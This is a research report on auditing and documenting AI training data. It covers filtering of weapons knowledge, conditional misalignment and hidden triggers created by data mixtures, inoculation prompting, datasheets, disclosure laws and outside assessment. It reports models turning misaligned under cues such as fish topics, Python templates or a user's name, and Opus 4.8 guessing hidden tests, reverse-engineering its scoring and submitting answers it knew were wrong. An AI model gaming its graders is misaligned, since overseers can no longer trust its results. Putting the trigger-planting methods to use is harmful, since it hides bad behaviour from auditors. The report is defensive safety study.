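The team tried six ways of scoring documents, ranging from a search for dangerous names to a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text. Sonnet did best on synthetic test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that are flagged with the share of flagged documents that are harmful). Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94, as the filter.

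Adding Sonnet as a second check on the documents backfired, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained with no filter. Anthropic's researchers suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to compare classifiers. A classifier that looks accurate on synthetic examples may therefore choose the wrong documents in a real corpus.

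With the small model alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the above-chance accuracy. Tests of general knowledge, science, prose and code showed no significant loss.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used two stages to filter out biology that could be relevant to weapons. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the corpus passed and needed no further check. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then review the rest and return harmless ones to the corpus.

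| | Anthropic's filter | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Stages used | One fine-tuned classifier | Blocklist alone, or blocklist and then classifier |
| Documents removed | Not published | 8.42% in pretraining; 9.36% (blocklist alone) or 4.96% (both stages) in midtraining |
| Cost | Not published | Classifier used 0.83% of training compute; the full run took 1.5 days on 80 H100 chips |
| Measured effect | A third of above-chance accuracy lost | Accuracy at chance when the model couldn't see the answer options |

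The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. But they could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, as it would for a model with a search tool.

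*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), a follow-up, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In its experiments, a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters learned medicine as if it had been trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the method became more effective as models grew.

Companies publish little about their own filters. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of an open-weights model, but Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the leading labs are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the things removed, but nothing related to the model's character. It doesn't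 state how much of the corpus the removed material made up or what difference the filter made.

### Why character is harder to filter out

Filtering out toxic text has protected models against attack less reliably than filtering out dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on filtered data, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. When they tested models from one of those studies, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

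Their hypothesis is that knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model is unlikely to guess a laboratory result it has never read, but it can learn flattery from film publicity, job applications and customer service transcripts, and no topic filter would remove all of those.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight fields made it misaligned to a similar degree. If a filter removed only the bad advice about cars, wrong answers in the other seven fields could still produce the same character.

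It is also harder to tell whether a character filter has worked than whether a knowledge filter has. A model that scores at chance on a well-designed knowledge test probably lacks the knowledge, but a model that never lies during a test may still lie in a situation the test didn't cover.

Anthropic's researchers suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. They think this might make a model both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it, but they tested neither effect. The first seems plausible, since the strategies are knowledge a model could learn from the papers. The nearest evidence on inclination comes from the alignment pretraining study, where filtering out most text about AI had an uncertain benefit and adding favourable documents had a larger one.

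Replacing dangerous knowledge with falsehoods did not work in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers had a language model rewrite documents on the filtered subject to make them wrong, then added them to the training data. The models' scores on the subject often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the multiple-choice questions. If so, the documents raised scores because of their topic, even though their claims were false.

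### Using forecasts to choose what to delete

A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for a language model to judge every row. Chen and colleagues turned their forecaster, which combines a reading of the data with past failure rates, into a filter. In each round, the system forecasts which failures the dataset would cause, and a classifier given the forecast deletes rows that show those failures. The rounds continue until no forecast exceeds the level expected from harmless data.

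The forecast helps the classifier find bad rows, though not all kinds equally well. In a test set with known answers, a quarter of the rows showed sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The classifier caught 2% of these rows without the forecast and 21% with it. Part of the gain came from the prompt's wording, because a more neutral prompt without the forecast caught 9%.

The main test used 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations, all of which had passed content moderation. The filter removed 244 rows. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the rest and measured how much more often each model chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than it had before training. Of the methods compared, the filter led to the smallest increase on all four models, though on one it tied with a classifier that hadn't seen the forecast.

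Deleting 244 rows at random is a stricter comparison, because any deletion also reduces the amount of data the model sees. The researchers ran it on three of the same models and one other.

| Model | All 1,000 rows | 244 rows deleted by the filter | 244 rows deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
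| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The figures are percentage points of added misalignment, averaged over 15 failure modes. Filtering led to less added misalignment than random deletion on two models, but more on GPT-4.1. The result on GPT-4.1 was the same when the forecaster made a second, independent selection, and the researchers have no tested explanation for it. Random deletion also doubled the added misalignment in Qwen3.5-4B, which would be surprising if a few bad rows caused the misalignment. Chance differences between small datasets may be as large as most of the effects in the table.

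Filtering showed no clearer benefit in conversation. An auditor model held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge scored how concerning the version's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on all the rows raised the average score by 0.13, and fine-tuning on the filtered rows raised it by 0.09, with overlapping error ranges. When the clustering of scores by failure mode is taken into account, the interval for the filtered model runs from −0.20 to +0.40, so even the rise is uncertain. In conversations of 10 turns, the filtered model did no better than the unfiltered one.

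UltraChat may have contained too little harm for any filter to matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced 100 of the 1,000 rows with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. This kind of filter seems useful when a dataset contains a distinct group of bad answers. There is no good evidence that it improves behaviour when the data has no obvious faults, which is the harder case for a subject-matter audit.

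### Misalignment that survives in familiar contexts

Instead of deleting suspect data, a developer might mix it with a larger amount of good data, or train on good data afterwards. Both methods make a model look better on standard tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that misalignment can remain in contexts that resemble the bad data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained something poisonous, and the other 80% were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness didn't fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip. When a user asked about quick money "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned. The model had learned a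 character that appeared when a conversation involved fishing or the sea, even if it had nothing to do with food.

In the second experiment, the researchers mixed helpful chat with the insecure code from the original study of emergent misalignment. They tested each model twice, once with plain questions and once with an instruction to answer in a Python template.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python template |
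|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even a small amount of good data kept plain questions from revealing the problem, so a developer who used only those questions would have approved all of the models trained on these mixtures. But reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the mixture barely lowered GPT-4o's rate under the template.

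Training on good data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the template fell to 0.41%. The remaining risk was small, though the rate was still about ten times higher than on plain questions.

In the original study's control data, users asked for insecure code for purposes such as teaching a class. Training on this data is less safe than it seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero.

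Developers can also keep bad examples and add a line to the training prompt that requests or excuses the behaviour. This is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has used it with reward hacking. The added line can then trigger the behaviour when it appears in later prompts. One small dataset makes GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Hitler, and models trained on it without inoculation gave his name in 31% of answers when asked who they were. With inoculation, models from most training runs almost never did so, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when researchers put the training line back in the prompt. Some models also took on the persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because that instruction shared a few words with the training line.

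Inoculation did less harm when a model trained on answers it had written itself. After training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time when the prompt included the line used in training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so experiments that use another model's answers may overstate the risk of inoculation there.

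### When clean data strengthens an effect

In the recipe and code experiments, the bad data would have caused visible trouble if the developer had tested it alone. That test could miss the kind of examples reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026), which do almost nothing by themselves but change a model once clean data is added. The name refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

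The main experiment is a variant of the owl study. A teacher model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists didn't make the student answer in German, so the extra training steps weren't the cause.

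The effect doesn't require a hidden signal from a teacher. After training on archaic bird names requested by a user named Michael, Qwen3-8B answered him in a nineteenth-century character 8.1% of the time. Adding modern bird names requested by other people raised this to 71.9%. The increase was largest with modern names for the same species, which are close to the matched control an auditor would use to study the archaic names.

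A third experiment used examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on the hacking examples alone. When four-fifths of the data consisted of the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. The student can link the faint German tendency in the 5,000 lists to the task (continuing a list of numbers) or to the name. Both are present in every example, so the data are consistent with either link. Training favours the link that needs the smaller change to the model. The task is a much stronger feature of the prompt than one name, so the student links the tendency almost entirely to the task. The tendency doesn't show in an ordinary conversation because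 there are no number lists.

Clean lists contain the task without the tendency. They rule out the task as an explanation, which leaves the name. The share of the trait that ends up attached to the name is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of examples that carry the trait and *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists giving credit to the task and to the name, and *q* measures how closely the clean data matches the rest, from 0 to 1. The paper's illustrative values are *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 trait-carrying examples, the formula gives:

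| Clean data added | *c*/*n*ₚ | *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀) | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 unrelated examples (*q* = 0) | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 matching examples (*q* = 1) | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

Every row has the same trait-carrying examples. Only the data around them differs, and the share attached to the name rises from 3% to 76%.

Measurements inside the models fit this account. A student trained only on lists from the German-speaking teacher had shifted slightly towards German on every prompt, too little to affect its answers. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large when the prompt mentioned Michael, and close to zero otherwise. However, one model learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had trained on enough of the teacher's lists, which the regression does not predict.

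Nobody knows how common this effect is in real training data. The researchers deliberately constructed their datasets, used two small language models and mostly trained small additions to the weights. They didn't find the effect when they tested risky financial advice, because that data caused misalignment on its own. In earlier work on subliminal learning, replacing a quarter of the data with an unbiased teacher's output nearly eliminated the trait. Dilution can therefore weaken an effect, confine it to certain contexts or bring it out, and an auditor can't tell which will happen from the suspect examples alone.

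### Auditing the whole mixture

An audit that approves datasets one at a time can therefore fail even if every verdict is correct. The German number lists and the ordinary lists would each pass a separate trial run. Scoring each row has the same weakness, because a row has no fixed effect to measure.

The developer therefore needs to audit the mixture that the model will train on, in roughly its final proportions. Testing each combination of blocks separately is impractical, because a mixture of 40 blocks has 780 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. It is more realistic to train one model on a scaled-down copy of the mixture, then test it with 40 sets of prompts, each imitating one block. The set for the recipe data would mention fish, for example, and the set for the code data would ask for Python. A scaled-down copy can still give misleading results, because the effects in *Homeopathic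 Learning* depended on the number of examples as well as their proportions.

The auditor should also look for features that separate one block of data from the rest, such as a fixed system prompt, a template or a recurring name. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared. They suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this as a defence. This would be easy to do with a template, but it wouldn't help if the distinguishing feature is the subject itself, as with fish.

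Deleting a block also changes the mixture, so a developer should repeat the tests after filtering. Even then, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports that some altered datasets survive strong defences that work only on the data.

### The case for keeping unwanted text

Some researchers argue that a pretraining corpus should include a certain amount of bad material. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity on one of their two tests, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

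| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

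The forum text made the untreated model more toxic but made every treatment more effective. The most striking score, 2.6, is a little misleading, because steering that strongly also did the most damage to the model's general ability. Weak steering is better evidence, because it made the model trained on 4chan less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage to general ability. With steering, the benefit of adding forum text peaked at about 10% forum text and then shrank.

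Li and colleagues think a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, using the same direction in its activations for toxicity and unrelated concepts, so suppressing that direction damages other abilities. They think more examples give the model a direction more specific to toxicity, which a developer can suppress more safely. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations detected toxicity better when the model had been trained with 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average.

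The benefit in this experiment may come partly from variety or conversational style, because the models with forum text also trained on more text overall, and no model was trained on the same amount of polite forum text for comparison. The evidence on deliberate attacks is also weak. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on 4chan and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could be chance on 200 prompts. The results also may not extend to deception or power-seeking, which may be harder than toxicity to recognise in a single answer.

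The alignment pretraining study similarly found that documents about misbehaving AI improved a model's behavior after post-training if they were included throughout its training, but worsened it if they were included only late.

Filtering also discards data, which matters more when good text is scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that when developers have plenty of computing power but limited text, using no filter can produce the best language model. This finding is about how well models learn language in general, not how they behave. Deleting useful training can also weaken specific skills. Opus 4.8 became a worse negotiator when Anthropic removed the business training.

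The argument for keeping bad text is strongest in pretraining, where a model learns to predict many kinds of writer and later training determines which kind it writes like. The argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where the model learns to give the answers in the data as its own. If those answers are sycophantic or dishonest, removing or correcting them is safer, and the test with sycophantic business advice shows that removal can work. Precise, dangerous knowledge is also a good candidate for removal, because a model has little use for it and later training suppresses it only superficially.

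Tagging pretraining data is a compromise between removing flagged text and keeping it unlabelled. Earlier researchers had labelled each passage as toxic or non-toxic and then asked the finished model for non-toxic text. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this lowered toxicity to 19.0 on the test in the table but hardly changed it on the other test. The experiments with inoculation prompts suggest that a label used only on bad text could cue bad behaviour.

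In July 2026, Anthropic described GRAM, a method for keeping sensitive knowledge in separate modules of a model, which a developer can switch on or off. The company has not tried it at the scale of its leading models, and warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A tendency such as dishonesty would probably be even harder to confine to a module, because a model can pick it up from text on almost any subject.

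## What data documentation records and what it could flag

A developer who wants to test a mixture block by block needs to know what each block contains, who or what wrote it, and why someone added it. Researchers have proposed standard forms for recording these facts. They designed the forms to expose social bias and prevent misuse rather than to predict changes in a model's character, but some of the answers would help an auditor.

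### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for training data. The proposed form has about fifty questions on a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to answer by hand, because the main aim is to make them think about their choices.

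The questions on content cover what each item represents, whether it has a label, what errors the data contains and whether any of it might offend or threaten people. None is directly about topic. The questions on authorship cover who took part in the collection and whether people, instruments or software produced the data. Those on use cover past tasks, tasks to avoid and anything about the data that might affect future uses. The question about future uses comes closest to a subject-matter audit, but its examples are stereotyping, uneven quality of service, and financial or legal harm. Creators could mention a side effect there only if they already suspected one, and Gebru and colleagues accept that creators can't foresee every use.

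Data statements are a form of documentation specifically for language datasets. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) asks dataset creators to name the genre and topic of the texts, because both influence vocabulary and structure. Creators also describe the time and place of writing, the intended audience, and the backgrounds of the writers and annotators. In a "curation rationale", they explain which texts they chose and why.

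One worked example shows that a rationale can reveal things nobody could learn from the data alone. It describes about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. The researchers who collected them gathered search terms from feminist Facebook groups, added others by intuition, and then collected the timelines of some prolific users of those terms.

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) updated the form in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. Creators now list any topics, keywords or filters they used to select texts from a larger collection. They also link to documentation for the datasets they drew on directly. If someone built dataset C from B, and B from A, the statement for C links only to the documentation for B. An auditor looking for the model that wrote A would have to follow the links back to A, and one missing document would end the search.

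For machine-written text, the guide requests any available demographic information about the people whose language was used to train the generating system. This could explain why the text favours one dialect, but in the owl experiment, the entries for the owl-loving teacher and an ordinary copy of the same model would be identical.

The Google paper *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) draws on work with 12 teams on 22 cards and settles on 31 themes for documenting a dataset. Several matter for side effects, including known correlations in the data, advice on combining it with other datasets, and the record of models already trained on it. *Data Cards* also suggests noting unexpected behaviour that appears in use. Anthropic could have recorded the dishonesty on such a card for Opus 4.7's business training data to warn any team that wanted to reuse it, though the warning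 would have come too late to protect Opus 4.7 itself.

In the same project, teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset, along with its errors. They deleted questions they considered irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. They found it hardest to explain their decisions, because much of the reasoning had never been written down. Gebru and colleagues similarly found that product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread those questions through the form.

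### Measuring topics and formats in a corpus

Web corpora are too large for anyone to document their topics by reading them. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools to count and search text at scale, and ran sixteen analyses on ten public corpora. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. An automatic classifier found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. Elazar and colleagues argue that datasheets and data statements suit labelled datasets, and that pretraining corpora need their own documentation.

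None of the sixteen analyses sorts documents by topic, but an auditor could use the search tool to count texts that mention a robot and the word "kills", much as the filter in the alignment pretraining study did. The length counts are also useful. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile, another corpus, are exactly 8,194 characters long because someone cut a set of mathematics problems to that size. In the junk social media posts, length was the strongest warning sign of safety problems.

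*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, where format means the page's style, purpose and venue. It would label a research paper on computing "Science & Technology" and "Academic Writing". A large Llama model labelled sample pages, and the researchers used those labels to train two small classifiers, which then labelled 200 billion tokens of text.

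To see whether the two labels overlap, they computed the normalised mutual information between topic *T* and format *F*:

NMI(*T*; *F*) = 2*I*(*T*; *F*) / (*H*(*T*) + *H*(*F*))

*H* measures how varied a set of labels is, and *I* measures how much knowing one label helps predict the other. The score is 0 if the labels are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Topic and format scored about 0.10, so an auditor who knows a page's topic still knows little about its format.

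Automatic clustering, a common shortcut, would mostly miss differences in format. When Wettig and colleagues had a program group similar pages without predefined categories, the groups scored 0.46 for how well they matched topic but only 0.13 for format. Several of the fine-tuning experiments suggest that form matters at least as much as topic, so an auditor who relied on such groups would miss a likely cause of changes in a model's character.

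The study also shows that a developer can change a corpus's subject matter without intending to. FineWeb-Edu is a filter that keeps pages an automatic rater considers educational. When Wettig and colleagues matched only the mix of topics and formats that the filter produces, they kept up to 84% of its benefit on standard tests. A developer who documents this step only as "quality filtering" leaves out a large change in the corpus's subject matter.

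The categories are too broad for some audits. "Industrial" covers manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities, and text about rebellious AI would probably be scattered over several categories. But a developer can define narrower categories and train new classifiers. Each classifier has only 140 million parameters, so running two over a corpus would take roughly 1.4% of the computation needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same text.

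Wettig and colleagues measured how topics affect test scores, not character. They trained 512 models, each with 50 million parameters, on different mixtures of data and fitted a formula that predicts performance from the proportions. In principle, a developer could do the same for honesty, although models that small probably can't have a stable character. They also optimised topics and formats separately and multiplied the results, which would miss a side effect that appears only when a particular topic and format are combined, such as stories about villains rewritten as an assistant's answers.

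### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission provides a template, which it calls a "common minimal baseline", in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights.

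In keeping with this purpose, the form requires providers to state the data's size and broad types, such as fiction or source code, and to describe its sources. Providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. This list helps a publisher more than an auditor of subject matter, since one large site can cover many subjects. Elazar and colleagues found that even the most common site in C4, a widely used corpus, supplied less than 0.05% of the pages.

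The section on synthetic data is more relevant because providers have to identify the models that generated it. An auditor could use this to check whether the generating model and the new model might share a base model. But the form does not require providers to disclose the generating model's system prompt, which was the only source of the trait in the owl experiment.

California passed its own law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and developers first had to comply by 1 January 2026. They must publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, how it serves the system's purpose, the types of labels, any cleaning, and whether they used synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this may be of little help to an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok learned from a particular drawing.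 The summary may name a source and a collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

Grok's developer, xAI, is challenging the law in court, arguing in part that it exposes trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against the company, and on 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that decision. Popular AI reports that the court had published no ruling by 28 November. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state's reply that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

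Voluntary accounts can be just as general. In the training-data section of its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and mentions deduplication and classification. It gives no proportions or topics there and does not name the models that wrote the synthetic data. Anthropic reports elsewhere in the card that it removed the business training, and without that passage a reader could not have known that the training had existed.

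### Five known cases

Earlier experiments provide a test of these forms because the side effects of training on their data are already known. The table assumes that each dataset's creator fills in every field carefully and honestly but does not know what training on the data will do.

| Training data | Most useful existing entry | Would it raise a flag before training? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
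| Text about misbehaving AI | Topic, in a data statement | Perhaps, if a reviewer already worries about this topic | How the text portrays the AI |
| Outdated bird names | Date and place of writing, in a data statement | Perhaps, if the date is that of the original names | The likely effect of old vocabulary |
| Insecure code | Known errors, in a datasheet | Yes, if the creator knows about the flaws | Whether the user asked for flawed code |
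| Numbers from a biased teacher | Generating model, in the EU summary | No | The teacher's system prompt and base model |
| Villain-themed questions and answers | Genre and topic, in a data statement | Perhaps, because of the dark content | The effect of combining this topic with this format |

Only the insecure code would likely prompt an outright warning. The same entry would also flag the much less harmful control data, in which users had asked for insecure code.

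A topic label is similarly blunt for text about AI. A reviewer who removed everything with that label would also remove the favourable documents.

What the documentation shows about the bird names depends on which date the creator enters. Someone who compiled the file in 2025 could truthfully write "2025", which would give no sign that the names came from the nineteenth century. Even a nineteenth-century date would suggest only that the names were old.

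Documentation fails most clearly on the number lists, because their creator could answer every question truthfully and reveal nothing unusual. A question about disturbing content would flag the villain-themed answers, but it would also flag the human-written web pages that inspired them, even though those pages did little harm.

### Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8

AI companies have records besides public forms. In its review of Opus 4.8's training data, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand reinforcement-learning transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

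This method can find behaviour too rare for people to catch by reading a small sample, such as Opus 4.8's speculation about its graders. Sometimes the model chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. It also worked backwards from a known baseline score to the scoring formula, and submitted answers that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Other episodes revealed faults in the tasks, such as some environments where the model could recover the correct solution from the project's version history.

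The review covered the model's behaviour during training, not the corpus beforehand. Anthropic uses it to decide what to look for in the model's real-world behaviour. If a model became slightly less honest on every subject, it might not produce any single transcript that looked alarming.

The reviewer, Opus 4.7, is also the model whose business training had contributed to dishonesty. Nothing suggests that this distorted its summaries, and people checked some of the underlying transcripts. Still, comparing its ratings with those of an unrelated model on the same sample would be an easy precaution.

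Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate but noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would be good to have better measurements.

### Assessment by outsiders

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators examine how a developer trained a model as well as how the finished model behaves. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for problems that don't show in the product. Outsiders also have little reason to trust a company's assurances about data they can't see.

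The proposal has three parts:

- Checkpoint evaluations: outsiders test copies of the model saved at different stages of training.
- Data inspections: they examine fine-tuning datasets, reinforcement-learning tasks, scoring systems and the model's attempts.
- Process reviews: the developer documents each change it made during training and what prompted it.

Apollo Research wants these assessments mainly to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and sets other uses aside. Much of the design would also suit a subject-matter audit. One suggested pilot starts from two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and the developer shares only the data used between them. If honesty had fallen between two such checkpoints of Opus 4.7, an outsider could have searched a small part of the training data for the cause. A process review would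 have shown when Anthropic noticed the dishonesty and what else it changed in response.

Both those checks happen after at least some training. Data inspections could happen before training, although Apollo Research does not discuss them for that purpose. In one version, the evaluator sends the developer grading prompts, and the developer runs them on the data and returns only the scores. An auditor could send topic and format classifiers in the same way and receive a table of proportions without seeing any documents.

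Secrecy is the main obstacle. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. Short secrets are harder to contain because an evaluator can't forget them, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research also acknowledges that developers hesitate to grant access until good evaluation methods exist, but evaluators need access to develop those methods.

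Examining the data is less likely to delay a model's release than testing the finished model, because outsiders can do it while training continues. A subject-matter audit gets only part of this advantage. If it finds a problem halfway through training, the developer would have to repeat part of the run to fix the current model, though the finding may help with the next one.

### Publishing the data

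Publishing the full training data would let anyone look for problems in it. Much of what researchers know about accidental patterns comes from models whose data is public. Goodfire and Murray et al. could trace faults in Ai2's models to particular training examples because Ai2 had released the data. Vetter et al. did not have access to the pretraining text of the models they studied.

There are serious objections to publishing training data, however. Elazar and colleagues estimate that one large corpus, the English part of mC4, contains about 200 million email addresses. Publication could also expose copyrighted text and give competitors data that was expensive to produce. Elazar and colleagues also remark that even if OpenAI or Google shared its training data, the scale would make it unclear where to start. Outsiders would also need a lot of computing power to test a suspicion by retraining.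 Publication is most practical for fine-tuning data, which is smaller and which the developer often commissioned or generated itself.

### New fields for side effects

Adding fields to existing forms would be less drastic. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) recommends only a few extra questions for datasheets, because the standard form already covers some of what a security reviewer needs. The form also covers some of what someone checking for effects on character needs. The table shows how a developer might fill in new fields for the invented negotiation dataset from the beginning of this report, if a model rather than people had written the dataset.

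| New field | Example entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Topic by format | Price negotiation, advice in conversation; 2,000 items; average reply 180 words |
| Writer and selection | Model X, same base as the student; system prompt attached; hesitant replies discarded |
| Forecast side effects | Deception 20%, hostility 5%; forecast based on a reading of the data and 60 earlier runs |
| Trial result | False statements: 11%, compared with 5% after matched gardening data; one training run each |
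| Mixture test | False statements in a small copy of the full mixture: 5% on ordinary prompts, 14% on prompts about prices |

The field on the writer contains two warnings that a reader of the conversations might miss. A shared base model makes hidden transfer possible, and discarding hesitant replies could teach the student to sound too certain. For the number lists, this field would have shown the instruction to love owls. For the villain-themed data, the first field would have shown an unusual combination of topic and format, but someone would still have needed to know that the combination was risky.

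Forecasts need careful wording. In ordinary data, most alarms from today's best forecaster would probably be false, so developers might learn to ignore the field. They might also skip a trial because the forecast was low. The record of earlier trials may be more valuable than the forecast itself, since the formula used by Chen and colleagues relied heavily on past failure rates. A company that recorded every trial's outcome in a standard form would gradually build the evidence that better forecasts require.

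The mixture test doesn't really belong in a dataset's own documentation, because its result depends on everything else in the training run. Developers therefore need a separate document for each mixture, stating the mixture's proportions.

Documentation for reinforcement learning needs a different field, because the model's answers don't exist before training. The most useful question would be whether the model could score higher by lying, bluffing or hiding something. For the business training of Opus 4.7, a truthful answer might have revealed the danger, even without a theory of how business as a topic affects a model.

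If one datasheet took half a day, documenting 10,000 blocks by hand would take one person more than 20 years. Automatic tools can measure topic, format and length for the whole corpus, but they can't supply a creator's reasons, and Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because it would remove the need to reflect. It would make sense to measure pretraining text automatically and write answers by hand only for fine-tuning data and reinforcement-learning tasks, where there are fewer blocks and each can have a strong effect.

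The new fields would also contain some of a company's most sensitive information. A system prompt, a selection rule or the proportions of a mixture may fit into a few lines, and Apollo Research considers secrets this short the hardest to protect. Companies are therefore unlikely to publish these entries, but they could show them to an outside assessor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only which tests they ran and what they found.

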